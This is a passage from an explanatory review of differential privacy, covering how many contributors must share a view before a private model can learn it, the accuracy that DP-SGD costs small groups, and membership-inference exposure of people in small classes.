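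A model's size limits how much it can keep about each person. Morris and colleagues estimate that language models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words), that capacity comes to 0.002 bits per token, or about 20 bits for someone who wrote 10,000 tokens. But it need not be spread evenly, and the same capacity could hold 1,000 bits about each of 29 million people, which leaves plenty of room for contributors unlike any others.

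They also found that unintended memorization falls once the data outgrow a model's capacity. This effect differs from the one in the cluster theorems. Adding a billion texts by other people may use up capacity, but it doesn't show which of a lone contributor's details are typical of her community.

Datasets contain many communities, and Feldman and colleagues prove that the minimum amounts of information a model must keep about each one add up. A model may therefore have to memorize a great deal even when every community has more than one contributor. With 10,000 Gaussian communities of nine contributors each, and 1,000 features, the minimum is about 110 bits per community and more than a million bits in total. The minimum for each community is also proportional to how much the model improves on guessing, so a model can always store less about a small group by recognizing its members less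 accurately.

### Who counts toward n

The theorems assume that each record is an independent draw from the community, but data from people often violate this assumption. If one member writes ten posts, her job, hometown and turns of phrase recur in all of them. Averaging the posts cancels the differences between them but not the traits that set her apart from other members, so the ten posts provide little more evidence about the community than one would. In the sparse case, an algorithm that counted posts would classify all her stable traits as traits of the community, because they agree across the ten posts.

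Relatives, or members of a single congregation, fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If the individual variation of any two contributors has correlation r, n people count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Ten people with r = 0.2 count as 3.6, which would put the Gaussian minimum at about 280 bits instead of 100. At that correlation, people from the same congregation never count as more than five, however many contribute. This is only a rough adaptation, since the theorems don't cover dependent records, but it suggests that ten contributors from ten towns protect one another much better than ten from one town.

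Community members who don't share the view may not count toward n either. If two of ten members hold a minority position, and their records differ from those of the other eight in ways that matter for predicting it, then n for that position is two.

### Communities that overlap with the majority

Both sets of theorems also assume that communities are independent, so a model can learn nothing about one community from data on the others. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. Members of a real community write in the same language as the majority, use the same hospitals and share many of its opinions. This overlap could lower or raise the amount a model has to keep.

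A model can keep less about each person when other people's data show which kinds of details matter. Suppose a community has 32 marks among 1,000 features, and the majority's records show that only 100 of those features, including all 32 marks, ever bear on questions about dying. The marks are then about a third of the candidates instead of 3 percent, so by the inverse-square rule for sparse clusters, the model needs roughly a hundredth as many features. A large language model has already learned much of this kind of background from other text, so the figure of 1,000 bits best fits a model that starts from nothing.

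A model must keep more when overlap makes members harder to tell apart from everyone else. In the Gaussian problem, the minimum grows with the inverse fourth power of the correlation between a member's record and the community's profile. If that correlation halves, then by the same scaling about 16 members would have to contribute, instead of one, before any model could recognize new members reliably. That model would still have to hold about 1,000 bits in total about the contributors.

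How much a model must keep about each person also depends on the kind of view. A community whose members all cite the same religious rule resembles a sparse cluster, and a few independent contributors may be enough to separate the rule from their personal details. A community whose members lean slightly one way on many questions is closer to a Gaussian cluster, where each added contributor helps much less. Feldman and colleagues argue that the Gaussian case is a reasonable model for language models, because these represent similar passages as nearby points in a space with many dimensions. They don't test this on text, and they leave open whether memorization falls even more slowly than d/n in some problems. If it falls more slowly for human values, going from one contributor to ten would cut the total by less than a factor of ten.

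## How many people must share a view before a private model can learn it?

Without a privacy guarantee, a model can learn a view from a single contributor if it retains enough of her record. Differential privacy limits how much any one contributor can change the model, so the model may be able to learn a view only if several contributors share it. In the survey example, the number needed depends almost entirely on ε.

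### The most a private model can learn

Suppose k members of the community took part and all gave the same answer, while the other records leave the ten answers equally likely. Feldman's limit for a single contributor is e^ε/10 + δ. It extends to groups because epsilon adds up across people's answers just as it does across one person's posts. Changing k answers can therefore make an outcome at most e^(kε) times as likely, a property called group privacy.

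Now take ten versions of the dataset that differ only in which answer the community gave, and pick any further version as a reference. A model trained on the reference version gives each answer with some probability, and the ten probabilities add up to 1. Switching to the version where the community chose a particular answer can multiply that answer's probability by at most e^(kε). Averaged over the ten versions, the model therefore gives the community's answer with probability at most

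e^(kε) / 10

This ignores δ. For ten people at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, including it would add less than 0.00001.

At ε = 1, the ceiling is 27 percent for one person and 74 percent for two. For three people, the formula exceeds 100 percent, so it sets no limit. At ε = 0.1, the ceiling is only 16 percent for five people and stays below 100 percent for up to 23 people.

Comparing the ten versions with each other gives a tighter ceiling. Let a be the average chance that the model gives the community's answer. When the community chose something else, the model gives any particular wrong answer with average probability (1 − a)/9. By group privacy, a can be at most e^(kε) times that, so

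a ≤ e^(kε) / (e^(kε) + 9)

This never reaches 1. At ε = 1, it allows 23 percent for one person and 69 percent for three.

Both ceilings depend on how likely the model would be to give the answer without the community's records. If it could already guess the community's view half the time from the rest of the data, privacy does little to stop it from giving that view. A view that contradicts everything else in the data needs more supporters. If the model would otherwise give an answer only 1 percent of the time, then at ε = 1 three people's records can raise that to at most 20 percent, and four people's to at most 55 percent.

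Feldman also converts the ceiling for lone contributors into a loss of accuracy. In the earlier Zipf example, a model that learned nothing from singletons lost about 7 percentage points. A private model with ε = 1 can learn a little from them but still loses at least 5.8 points. With ten possible answers, capping memorization scores at 0.5 reduces accuracy as much as setting ε to about 1.8, so the losses in Feldman's table for that cap also apply to private training at ε = 1.8.

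### What a private method can achieve

A ceiling doesn't show that any method can reach it. If the developer knows who belongs to the community and has to protect only their answers, a standard method called the exponential mechanism works well. It counts the community's votes for each answer, then picks an answer at random, giving each one a weight of e^(ε × votes/2). The division by two is there because changing one person's answer lowers one count and raises another. When all k members agree, their answer has weight e^(kε/2) and the other nine have weight 1 each, so the method gives the community's answer with probability

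e^(kε/2) / (e^(kε/2) + 9)

| People at ε = 1 | People at ε = 0.1 | Simple ceiling | Tighter ceiling | Exponential mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 30 | no limit | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 50 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 100 | no limit | over 0.99 | 0.94 |

The probabilities depend on k and ε only through their product, so the same set applies to both values of ε. If ε falls to a tenth of its value, it takes ten times as many people to get the same result. To be right 90 percent of the time at ε = 1, any private method needs at least five people, and the exponential mechanism needs nine. At ε = 0.1, those numbers rise to 44 and 88. The same relation holds for methods that add noise to counts, because hiding one person's vote takes noise of about 1/ε votes, and a group stands out only if it is larger than the noise.

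Because these formulas don't include the size of the dataset, the number of contributors who support a view matters, but their share of the total doesn't. A community of 1,000 in a country of 50 million would have, on average, one member in a survey of 50,000 people and ten in a survey of 500,000. At ε = 1, the larger survey would raise the chance of a correct answer from 15 to 94 percent, although the community's share of the sample would be the same.

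Real surveys ask more than one question, and a privacy guarantee that covers a whole person has to cover all her answers. If a developer splits ε = 1 evenly over 20 questions, each question gets 0.05, and the exponential mechanism needs 176 people instead of nine to get any one question right 90 percent of the time.

Members may also disagree. If six of ten choose one answer and four choose another, then at ε = 1 the method gives the first answer about 57 percent of the time and the second about 21 percent. More than a fifth of the time, it gives one of the eight answers that nobody in the community chose.

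Free text raises the number again, because there is no fixed list of possible answers. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) describes the usual method, which goes back to work on releasing search queries. The method counts how many people contributed each item, adds noise, and releases only the items whose noisy count passes a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that an item from only one person is almost never released. If each person contributes one view, and the chance of releasing a view held by only one person must stay below one in a million, the threshold is about 14 at ε = 1 and about 132 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, a view with 14 supporters would be released about half the time.

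### When common groups are learned and rare ones are not

A private model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for groups below the threshold. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, analyze data with a few large subpopulations and many tiny ones. They assume that each subpopulation has one correct label and that knowing the labels of some subpopulations doesn't help predict the labels of others.

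Under these assumptions, Sanyal and colleagues prove that a private learner often misclassifies any subpopulation with fewer than about (log 2)/ε examples, provided δ is small enough. At ε = 0.1, that means fewer than six examples. The probability of misclassification is more than a third of the best blind guess's error rate, so it exceeds 30 percent for ten equally likely answers. In that case, the ceilings above are much stricter and imply an error rate above 80 percent for five people at ε = 0.1. The result by Sanyal and colleagues is more useful for yes-or-no questions, where the simple ceiling quickly stops limiting anything.

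They also prove that a private learner can have an overall error below 2.5 percent while its error on the tiny subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. The result holds in the limit of very large datasets, for ε up to about 1.1 and a learner that makes no mistakes on subpopulations it has seen more than once.

Sanyal and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, which would be true for a yes-or-no question. But their proof assumes that no label has a prior probability above 10 percent, so a blind guess would be wrong at least 90 percent of the time. The learner in their proof does perform close to blind guessing on the minority, mostly because it lacks data. The proof uses ten times as many tiny subpopulations as the dataset has examples, so at least 97 percent of them never appear in the data. A learner with no privacy constraint would do almost as badly on them.

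Their worked example isolates the effect of privacy more clearly. It has 100,000 records, eight large subpopulations, 100,000 tiny ones and a yes-or-no question. The learner flips each contributor's answer with probability 0.475, which gives ε = 0.1, then takes the majority answer in each subpopulation. Its error is below 5 percent for the large subpopulations, almost all of which have more than 6,000 records. For a tiny subpopulation with three records that all agree, the learner is wrong about 46 percent of the time, although repeating their answer would always be right.

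This learner scrambles every answer separately, so each additional person adds noise as well as evidence, and the number of people it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. To be right 90 percent of the time at ε = 0.1, it needs about 650 people who agree. The exponential mechanism, which adds its randomness after counting, needs 44 for a yes-or-no question.

A strict enough privacy guarantee can close the accuracy gap between groups, but only by making the model inaccurate for everyone. Sanyal and colleagues prove that when ε shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, even the large subpopulations fall below the threshold. In the worked example, where each large subpopulation has about 10,000 records, that happens at an ε of around 0.00007.

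### One sequence or many

For a language model, the question becomes how many pieces of text must express a view. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, is a useful test because its developers used differential privacy throughout pretraining. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of one long document or several short documents packed together.

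In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide a fact if many sequences contain information about it. The formal guarantee is looser, because at ε = 2 one sequence can make an output up to 7.4 times as likely. If the model would otherwise say something once in a million attempts, one sequence could raise that to about seven in a million, which is consistent with the informal description. But if the model were equally likely to give any of ten answers, one sequence could raise the chance of one of them from 10 to 74 percent. The guarantee therefore protects an unusual statement in someone's own words much more strongly than their position on a question with a few standard answers.

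For the one-in-a-million statement, group privacy stops setting a limit at seven sequences, which need not come from seven people. According to Sinha and colleagues, the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. If one woman's essay fits in a single sequence and appears seven times, the combined guarantee is ε = 14, which allows an output to become 1.2 million times as likely. Sinha and McKenna say that it would be better to protect all of a user's data together where developers know which data belong to whom.

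Tests of memorization show the same dependence on repetition. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan and Alabi (2025) point out in *Extracting Memorized Data from a Differentially Private Language Model* that most samples in such a test probably occur only once. They chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, and VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them word for word. Gemma 2, a non-private model with twice as many parameters, completed 10.9 percent. They counted repetitions in the Pile, not in VaultGemma's training data, so the test can't show how many copies VaultGemma needed to memorize a passage.

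VaultGemma's benchmark scores also suggest that private training hurts performance more on rare facts than on common patterns. On TriviaQA, a test of quiz questions, it scored 11 percent, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. On a multiple-choice test of everyday social reasoning, the scores were 46 and 49 percent. The two models differ in more than privacy, and random guessing would score about 33 percent on the second test, but the 29-point gap on TriviaQA is much larger than the 3-point gap on social reasoning.

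### False content in place of rare facts

A model that hasn't learned a rare view could omit it or say something false. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that privately trained models replaced rare facts with incorrect content. They had expected private training mainly to reduce how often models produced those facts.

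The researchers started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and no training data from after 2020, and trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with a unit of 512 tokens. The articles included 124 about AI, mostly on products that didn't exist in 2020, and 231 newer ones about science. They gave the model each article's title and had it write the article. They scored the results with FactScore, which uses a language model to split a text into small claims and check each one, here against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the article supports.

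| Further training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Further training without privacy raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 points. With ε = 16, less than one point of that gain remained, and with ε = 8 the model scored slightly lower than with no training on the articles. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for the AI articles, but the other drops were. The science articles lost less, probably because many of their concepts had already appeared elsewhere in GPT-J's training data. Private training also preserved what the model had learned in its original training, so a view already learned by a base model might survive private fine-tuning, but the privacy guarantee wouldn't cover the people it was first learned from.

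Five graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI topics. For the higher-scoring articles, they found support in the source for 54 percent of the non-private model's claims and 32 percent of the private model's (ε = 16). Their judgments often differed from the automatic ones, so the exact scores are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

VaultGemma did badly on the same topics. It scored 39.5 on the science articles, although its training data probably included them. Gemma 3 scored 50.4, and GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have seen the articles, scored 39.1.

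To find out how often a fact must occur for a model to learn it, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times, and training made 15 passes through the dataset. They counted facts as learned once the model assigned the right answer an average probability of at least 0.5.

Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared only once. At ε = 30, it needed 60 copies of a fact to learn it. At ε = 13 or lower, it did not learn any of the facts, even those with 60 copies. The paper gives both 7 and 30 as the number of copies needed at ε = 1,311, so that result is unclear. A version of GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 copies at ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts under any stricter guarantee.

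These failures come from the training method, DP-SGD, and not from the ceilings, since at ε = 13 group privacy would allow even a single copy to teach the model a fact. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains at every step, whereas the exponential mechanism answers one question from one set of counts. The exact numbers may not carry over to larger models, because the dataset had only 580 examples, with five facts at each frequency. The copies were also identical, whereas sixty people who share a view would each word it differently, and the experiment didn't test whether that variation would help or hurt. Still, current training methods could require far more people to share a view than the five to ten in the survey example.

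The false content seems to come from how the noise changes the model's predictions. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models spread probability over more possible next words, and that for unfamiliar topics the noise also changed which words ranked highest. They also tested a toy model that generates three-word statements from counts of which word follows which. As they added more noise to the counts, a larger share of its statements was false.

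When the researchers asked for an article on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, the private models described a shooter video game and invented details such as its weapons and developer. The non-private model was also wrong, but it at least described a scientific tool, one for generating molecular structures. These tests covered only facts, but if the same thing happens with values, a private model asked what a small community believes might describe in fluent detail a view that none of its members hold.

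## Does private training cost small groups more accuracy in practice?

In many experiments, DP-SGD lowers accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, but a group's size alone does not determine how much accuracy it loses. In other experiments, small groups lose no more than anyone else, or a large group loses the most. Trained models can be more accurate than the limits on private learning suggest, because real groups share a lot with the majority, or less accurate, because DP-SGD learns less than those limits allow.

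### How DP-SGD treats a rare record

DP-SGD repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Take a random batch of training records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its error on that record. A gradient has a direction and a length, and it is usually long when the model is badly wrong.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a fixed cap, C, shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
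4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is a setting called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the parameters a little in the resulting direction.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the total, and the noise hides changes of that size. Each repetition of these two steps adds to the overall epsilon.

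Suppose 500 of the survey's 50,000 contributors belong to a community, and each batch contains 200 records. An average batch has two community members and 198 other people. The model already predicts most people fairly well, so their gradients have length 2, but it predicts the community badly, so its members' gradients have length 20. Let the cap be 1 and the noise multiplier 0.8. For simplicity, assume that all gradients within a group point the same way.

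| | 2 community members | 198 others |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each gradient | 20 | 2 |
| Group total before clipping | 40 | 396 |
| Group total after clipping | 2 | 198 |
| Total after clipping, relative to noise of 0.8 | 2.5 times | 248 times |

Clipping halves each ordinary gradient but cuts each community member's to a twentieth of its size, so the community's total falls from about a tenth of everyone else's to a hundredth. The noise is the same size for both groups, so it obscures the community's total far more.

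A higher cap would not solve this. With a cap of 20, no gradient shrinks, but the noise rises to 16. The community's total is then 40, still 2.5 times the noise, while everyone else's total drops from 248 times the noise to 25 times.

Smaller communities do much worse. Only about one batch in 50 includes any member of a five-person community. Over a full pass through the data (250 batches), the members' clipped gradients add up to 5, while the noise, which partly cancels across batches, adds up to about 12.6. Further passes help, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of passes and the noise only with its square root. After 60 passes, the five members' gradients total 300 against noise of about 98, and a lone contributor's total 60. These totals are a best case, since real gradients within a group don't all agree. Each pass also weakens the privacy guarantee.

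### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, compared private and non-private models on several tasks with unequal groups.

| Task | Large group | Small group | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs of faces | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | target below 10 |
| Positive or negative tone of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 |
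| Type of animal in a photograph | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 |
| Handwritten digits | about 6,000 of each other digit | 500 images of the digit 8 | 6.23 |

Private training lowered accuracy more for the small group in the first two tasks, and generally for the smaller classes in the third. Reptiles were an exception, since both models recognized them well even though there were relatively few images of them. For the digits, accuracy on 8 fell from 97 to 77 percent, while accuracy on 2, a well-represented digit, fell only from 99 to 98 percent.

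The tweet result is the most relevant to human expression, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Training on the tweets alone was too slow, so the researchers added a special emoji to 90 percent of them. The emoji depended on both the tweet's tone and its dialect, so a model could infer the tone from the emoji. The smaller group's results therefore partly reflect whether the private model learned what a rare emoji meant, rather than how well it handled the dialect.

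In the digit experiment, the model still reached 93 percent accuracy on the digit 8 with clipping alone or noise alone, but only 77 percent with both. The average gradient for the 8s rose to 170 during training and never fell below about 110, while those for well-represented digits fell from 23 to 11. With a cap of 1, clipping therefore removed about 99 percent of a typical gradient for an 8. The model learned so little from the 8s at each step that it kept getting them wrong, which kept their gradients large.

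In another experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Here the privacy guarantee applied to each person, though it was weaker than in the other tasks. The private and non-private models had about the same overall accuracy, roughly 18 percent, but the private models used a smaller range of words. They did worse than the non-private models for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and about equally well for people with larger ones. Popular words account for most correct predictions, so a model can fail to learn many unusual words with little effect on its overall accuracy.

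### Large groups can lose more

Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* and got a much worse result. They again used 500 images of the digit 8 and a similar epsilon, 6.55. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on the digit 2 and by 68 points on the digit 8, to 25 percent. Their private model and the earlier one had nearly the same training data and privacy guarantee, but their accuracy on the digit 8 differed by about 50 points, so the loss of accuracy evidently depends heavily on the details of training.

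Census data gave a different pattern. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict income from a US dataset called Adult and a Dutch one.

| Dataset | Group | People | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| Dutch, ε = 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| Dutch, ε = 2.66 | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% |

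Men lost more accuracy than women in both datasets, although they were the larger group in Adult and the two groups were almost equal in size in the Dutch data. The non-private Dutch model had also been more accurate for men, so the larger loss did not always fall on the group that the non-private model predicted less well.

The private model seems to have lost much of what distinguishes high earners, which may explain the Adult result. About a quarter of the people in that dataset earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 75 percent of the time. The private model's overall accuracy was 75.1 percent. Predicting a low income is wrong more often for men, because a larger share of them have high incomes.

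Xu and colleagues account for these results with a bound on the error that private training adds to a group's average gradient. If a batch contains bₖ members of group k, with gradients gᵢ, the expected error is at most

(1/bₖ) × (C/ε) + (1/bₖ) × Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)

The first term comes from the noise and shrinks as the batch includes more of the group's members. The second is the average length that clipping removes from the group's gradients. The analysis uses slightly different noise from standard DP-SGD, and ε here applies to one step. In the earlier example, the first term is 99 times as large for the community as for everyone else, and the second is 19 times as large. A big group can still lose more if its gradients are long enough, and in both census datasets the men's gradients were longer.

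### Groups of the same size can fare differently

Sanyal and colleagues separated the effect of a group's size from other differences between groups. They trained private models to predict gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with about 160,000 training images. They used 11 of the dataset's 39 other labeled attributes, such as hair color, to divide the images into as many as 2,048 subpopulations, and counted those with fewer than 40 test images as minorities. Accuracy on the minorities fell further behind as the privacy guarantee became stricter.

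Sanyal and colleagues then divided the same photographs using a different set of 11 attributes. The subpopulations had almost the same range of sizes, but this time private training did not cause a large accuracy gap for the small ones. They don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that some rare combinations of attributes don't change how the model should recognize gender, so it can learn the rule from other people's photographs.

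Another of their experiments ties the accuracy loss more closely to memorization. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, they used influence scores like those of Feldman and Zhang to find the training images that non-private models memorize and the test images that depend on them. They treated these images as the minority. Among private models with at least 75 percent overall accuracy, stricter privacy widened the accuracy gap between this minority and the rest. With still stricter privacy, overall accuracy collapsed and the gap narrowed, as their theory predicts.

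The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on law school records. Random forests don't use clipped gradients, so clipping can't be the only cause of the gap.

### Can tuning close the gap?

Some of the gap might come from poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a developer picks before training, such as the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the size of the adjustment at each step. Many early studies tuned these settings for the non-private model and reused them for the private one. De Oliveira and colleagues tuned the private model separately in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023) and concluded that it need not treat groups less equally than the non-private model.

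Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* on six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings for each private model. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six datasets. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six. It narrowed the gap on two of the four where it had widened, Adult and a dataset of criminal re-arrests, and removed it only on the re-arrest data. On the other two, CelebA and the digits, tuning didn't significantly reduce the gap.

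The disagreement comes partly from how the two teams measured performance. De Oliveira and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A model can rank people well within every group and still make more wrong decisions about one group, because its cutoff between "yes" and "no" suits the others better. Demelius and colleagues compared people with and without difficulty seeing in employment data, and found that private training widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy. On the Adult dataset, it widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC.

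De Oliveira and colleagues also had less of a gap to remove. When Demelius and colleagues reanalyzed those results, private training with reused settings significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets. Tuning fixed this on one income dataset but not on Adult.

Tuning is still useful, since private models with high accuracy after tuning had more predictable accuracy gaps between groups than models with reused settings. It is less likely to help the smallest communities, because developers usually choose the settings with the best average accuracy. Each tuning trial also reuses the training data, so a strict privacy guarantee has to account for those trials.

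### Can pretraining close it?

The strongest evidence that private training can treat groups equally comes from medical images. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues took a network trained without privacy on 14 million ordinary photographs and used DP-SGD to train it further on two collections of chest X-rays, with 224,000 and 377,000 images. At ε = 8, the private models had AUCs of 89.2 and 79.5 percent, compared with 90.0 and 81.1 percent for the same networks trained without privacy.

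For the larger collection, they compared groups defined by combinations of age, sex and race. Over 20 training runs, the private and non-private models had similar gaps between groups. The difference between the two kinds of model was close to zero on average for groups of all sizes, though it varied more among the smaller groups.

Pretraining can help because the network already recognizes edges, textures and shapes, so it has less to learn during private training. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov still found gaps in their face and animal experiments, which also started from networks pretrained on photographs. Berrada and colleagues used much larger batches, tuned the noise, and averaged the parameters from different points in training. They report that the gaps also stayed similar when they trained models from scratch on smaller datasets, so careful training may have mattered as much as pretraining.

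The task probably helped too. The signs of a disease on an X-ray are likely to be similar in people of different races and ages, so a model can learn much of what it needs for a small group from everyone else. It can't learn a community's unusual view about dying this way if that view is what sets the community apart. Berrada and colleagues caution that a group may need some minimum size to do as well under private training.

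Pretraining also helps less when the private data differ from the pretraining data. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) pretrained networks on upright images and then trained them privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a standard image network fell from 91 percent with no rotation to 66 percent at 22.5 degrees and 43 percent at 45 degrees. Xu and Chen also cite an objection by Tramèr and colleagues (2024) that many successful tests of this approach used similar images for both stages. This applies less to the X-ray results, because X-rays look very unlike ordinary photographs.

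The privacy guarantee also covers only the second stage of training. Berrada and colleagues used one pretraining collection of four billion images from public web pages, and such collections contain pictures of people. They regard the lack of a guarantee for pretraining as a minor limitation because developers can pretrain on data that isn't sensitive. It is more serious for rare perspectives, because a model may learn a community's view from one person's public posts during pretraining.

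### Evidence from language models

Demelius and colleagues report that Hansen and colleagues (2022) found larger gaps between groups under private training on two text datasets and one audio dataset. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma, which was trained privately from the start, with two non-private Gemma models, but it measures stereotypes, not accuracy by group.

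One test used pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which contained a stereotype. VaultGemma assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 58 percent of pairs, compared with 63 and 64 percent for the other models. A neutral result would be 50 percent. Results were mixed when the models wrote their own text. On multiple-choice questions and predictions from tables of personal data, the models mostly performed too close to chance for a useful comparison.

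Tenorio and colleagues suggest that private training weakened memorized associations between groups and stereotypes. But stereotypes are common in text, and differential privacy mainly limits what a model can learn from rare sequences, so VaultGemma may have had weaker preferences because it learned less overall. Tenorio and colleagues also cite Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who found that private fine-tuning could make models produce more stereotypes because examples that contradict a stereotype had less influence. This fits the Adult data, where the private model shifted toward the common answer. A model can rely less on stereotypes and still have learned too little about a small group to describe its views.

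Standard measures of language models can also fail to show what private training removes. In the Wikipedia experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, private models made more factual errors than non-private ones but often had better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity averages over every word, and most words in an article about an unfamiliar subject are ordinary.

### Which groups are likely to lose most?

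Xu and Chen offer a theory that combines several of these causes. They study a small image-recognition network with two layers, in which each class has a common distinguishing feature and a rare one. They prove that the error from privacy noise, for examples with a given feature, is at most proportional to

noise / (share of the data × strength of the feature × clipping factor)

The clipping factor is smaller when clipping removes more of the group's gradients. The formula gives an upper limit, but the researchers also prove a lower limit on the expected error, which changes in the same direction as the upper limit when share or strength changes. If everything else stays the same, halving a group's share or doubling the noise doubles the upper limit.

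This formula uses a community's share of the data, while the ceilings on private learning depend on the number of people. The two results are compatible because "noise" in the formula means the noise left after dividing by the batch size. If the survey and its batches both become ten times larger, the same epsilon can be met with a tenth of that noise. A community with the same share then has ten times as many members in each batch, and its error limit falls to a tenth.

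The proof assumes that the features of different groups have nothing in common, so it leaves out how a group can benefit from other people's data. That benefit may explain why some small groups in CelebA lost little accuracy. In the survey, a private model could therefore be much more accurate for one community of 50 members than for another of the same size. It may infer one community's view from attitudes that many other contributors share. If members of the other community resemble their neighbors in almost every respect but give the opposite answer, the neighbors' records train the model toward the wrong answer for them. The members' gradients then stay large, and clipping removes most of their effect on the model.

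Long gradients are thus a better warning sign of lost accuracy than small group size. A developer who knows which group each contributor belongs to can count how many members of each group have gradients above the cap. Xu and colleagues use such counts to set a separate cap for each group. But the counts come from private data, so they need noise too. If a batch has only two members of a group, the noise can easily be larger than the count.

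## Are people in small groups more exposed by ordinary models?

Ordinary classifiers, trained without differential privacy, expose people in small groups more on at least one measure. An attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data far more reliably for the smallest classes than for the largest. Group size explains only part of this, since groups that are hard to predict are also more exposed. The evidence from large language models is weaker, and the text researchers have extracted from them tends to be text that appeared more than once in the training data.

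### Membership inference on small classes

Hu, Pang and colleagues, in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in the Long Tail*, trained image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 2,500 training images and the smallest had as few as five. Their attack tries to identify a model's training images by comparing the model with 63 others trained on different samples of the data. They measured how many training images the attack could identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1 percent of the images left out of training.

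| Class | Training images | Accuracy on new images | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, moderately unequal data | 2,500 | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Smallest, moderately unequal data | 25 | 35.0% | 29.7% |
| Largest, very unequal data | 2,500 | 92.6% | 1.0% |
| Smallest, very unequal data | 5 | 3.5% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues describe three effects:

- **Amplification**: the attack identifies a larger share of training images as classes get smaller.
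- **Convergence**: as the attacker tolerates fewer false alarms, success drops sharply for large classes but stays about the same for small ones.
- **Polarization**: as the data become more unequal, the large classes become safer and the small ones more exposed. Between the balanced data and the most unequal data, the attack's success fell from 17 to 1 percent on one class and rose from 10 to 100 percent on another.

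There is good evidence that ordinary models expose people in small groups more. For the five-image class, the attack ranked every training image above every image left out of training, which had a 1 in 252 probability of happening by chance. A text classifier trained on newsgroup posts showed the same pattern.

Convergence may be partly a result of small numbers. If an attacker is tested on only 25 left-out images, one false alarm is a rate of 4 percent, so any limit below that allows none. This would explain why success on the 25-image class fell from 45 to 30 percent when the limit went from 5 to 2 percent, and did not fall further under stricter limits. Polarization is largely the same effect as amplification, because the small classes shrink as the data become more unequal.

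Making a model accurate for a small class doesn't necessarily protect the people in it. When Hu and colleagues started from a large pretrained image model, accuracy on the class with five training images rose from 3.5 to over 90 percent, but the attack still identified at least 54 percent of those images. The model must have recognized new images mostly from what it had learned in pretraining, but the five examples still had a detectable effect on it.

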